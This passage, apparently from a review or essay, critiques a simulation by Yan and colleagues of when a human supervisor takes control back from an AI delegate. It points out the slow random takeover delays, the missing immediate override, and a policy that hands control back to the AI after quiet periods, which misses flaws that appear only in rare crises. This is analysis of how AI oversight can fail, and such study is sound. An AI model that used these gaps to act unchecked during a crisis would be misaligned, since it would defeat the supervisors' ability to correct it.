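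The simulation depends on the supervisor noticing errors promptly, and control passes to the human after a random wait. If that wait averages 30 minutes, the human has only a 28% chance of taking over within ten minutes. Yan and colleagues say critical incidents may need an immediate override, which their model leaves out.

The policy is also designed for frequent errors that signal that more are likely. After a quiet period, it tends to return control to the AI, which is sensible if the danger has faded. But a flaw that appears only in a rare crisis would produce no earlier errors, so the policy would leave the AI in control when the crisis began. The model also fixes the size of the project, so it does not cover a government that takes on more confrontations because its delegate has had a quiet year.
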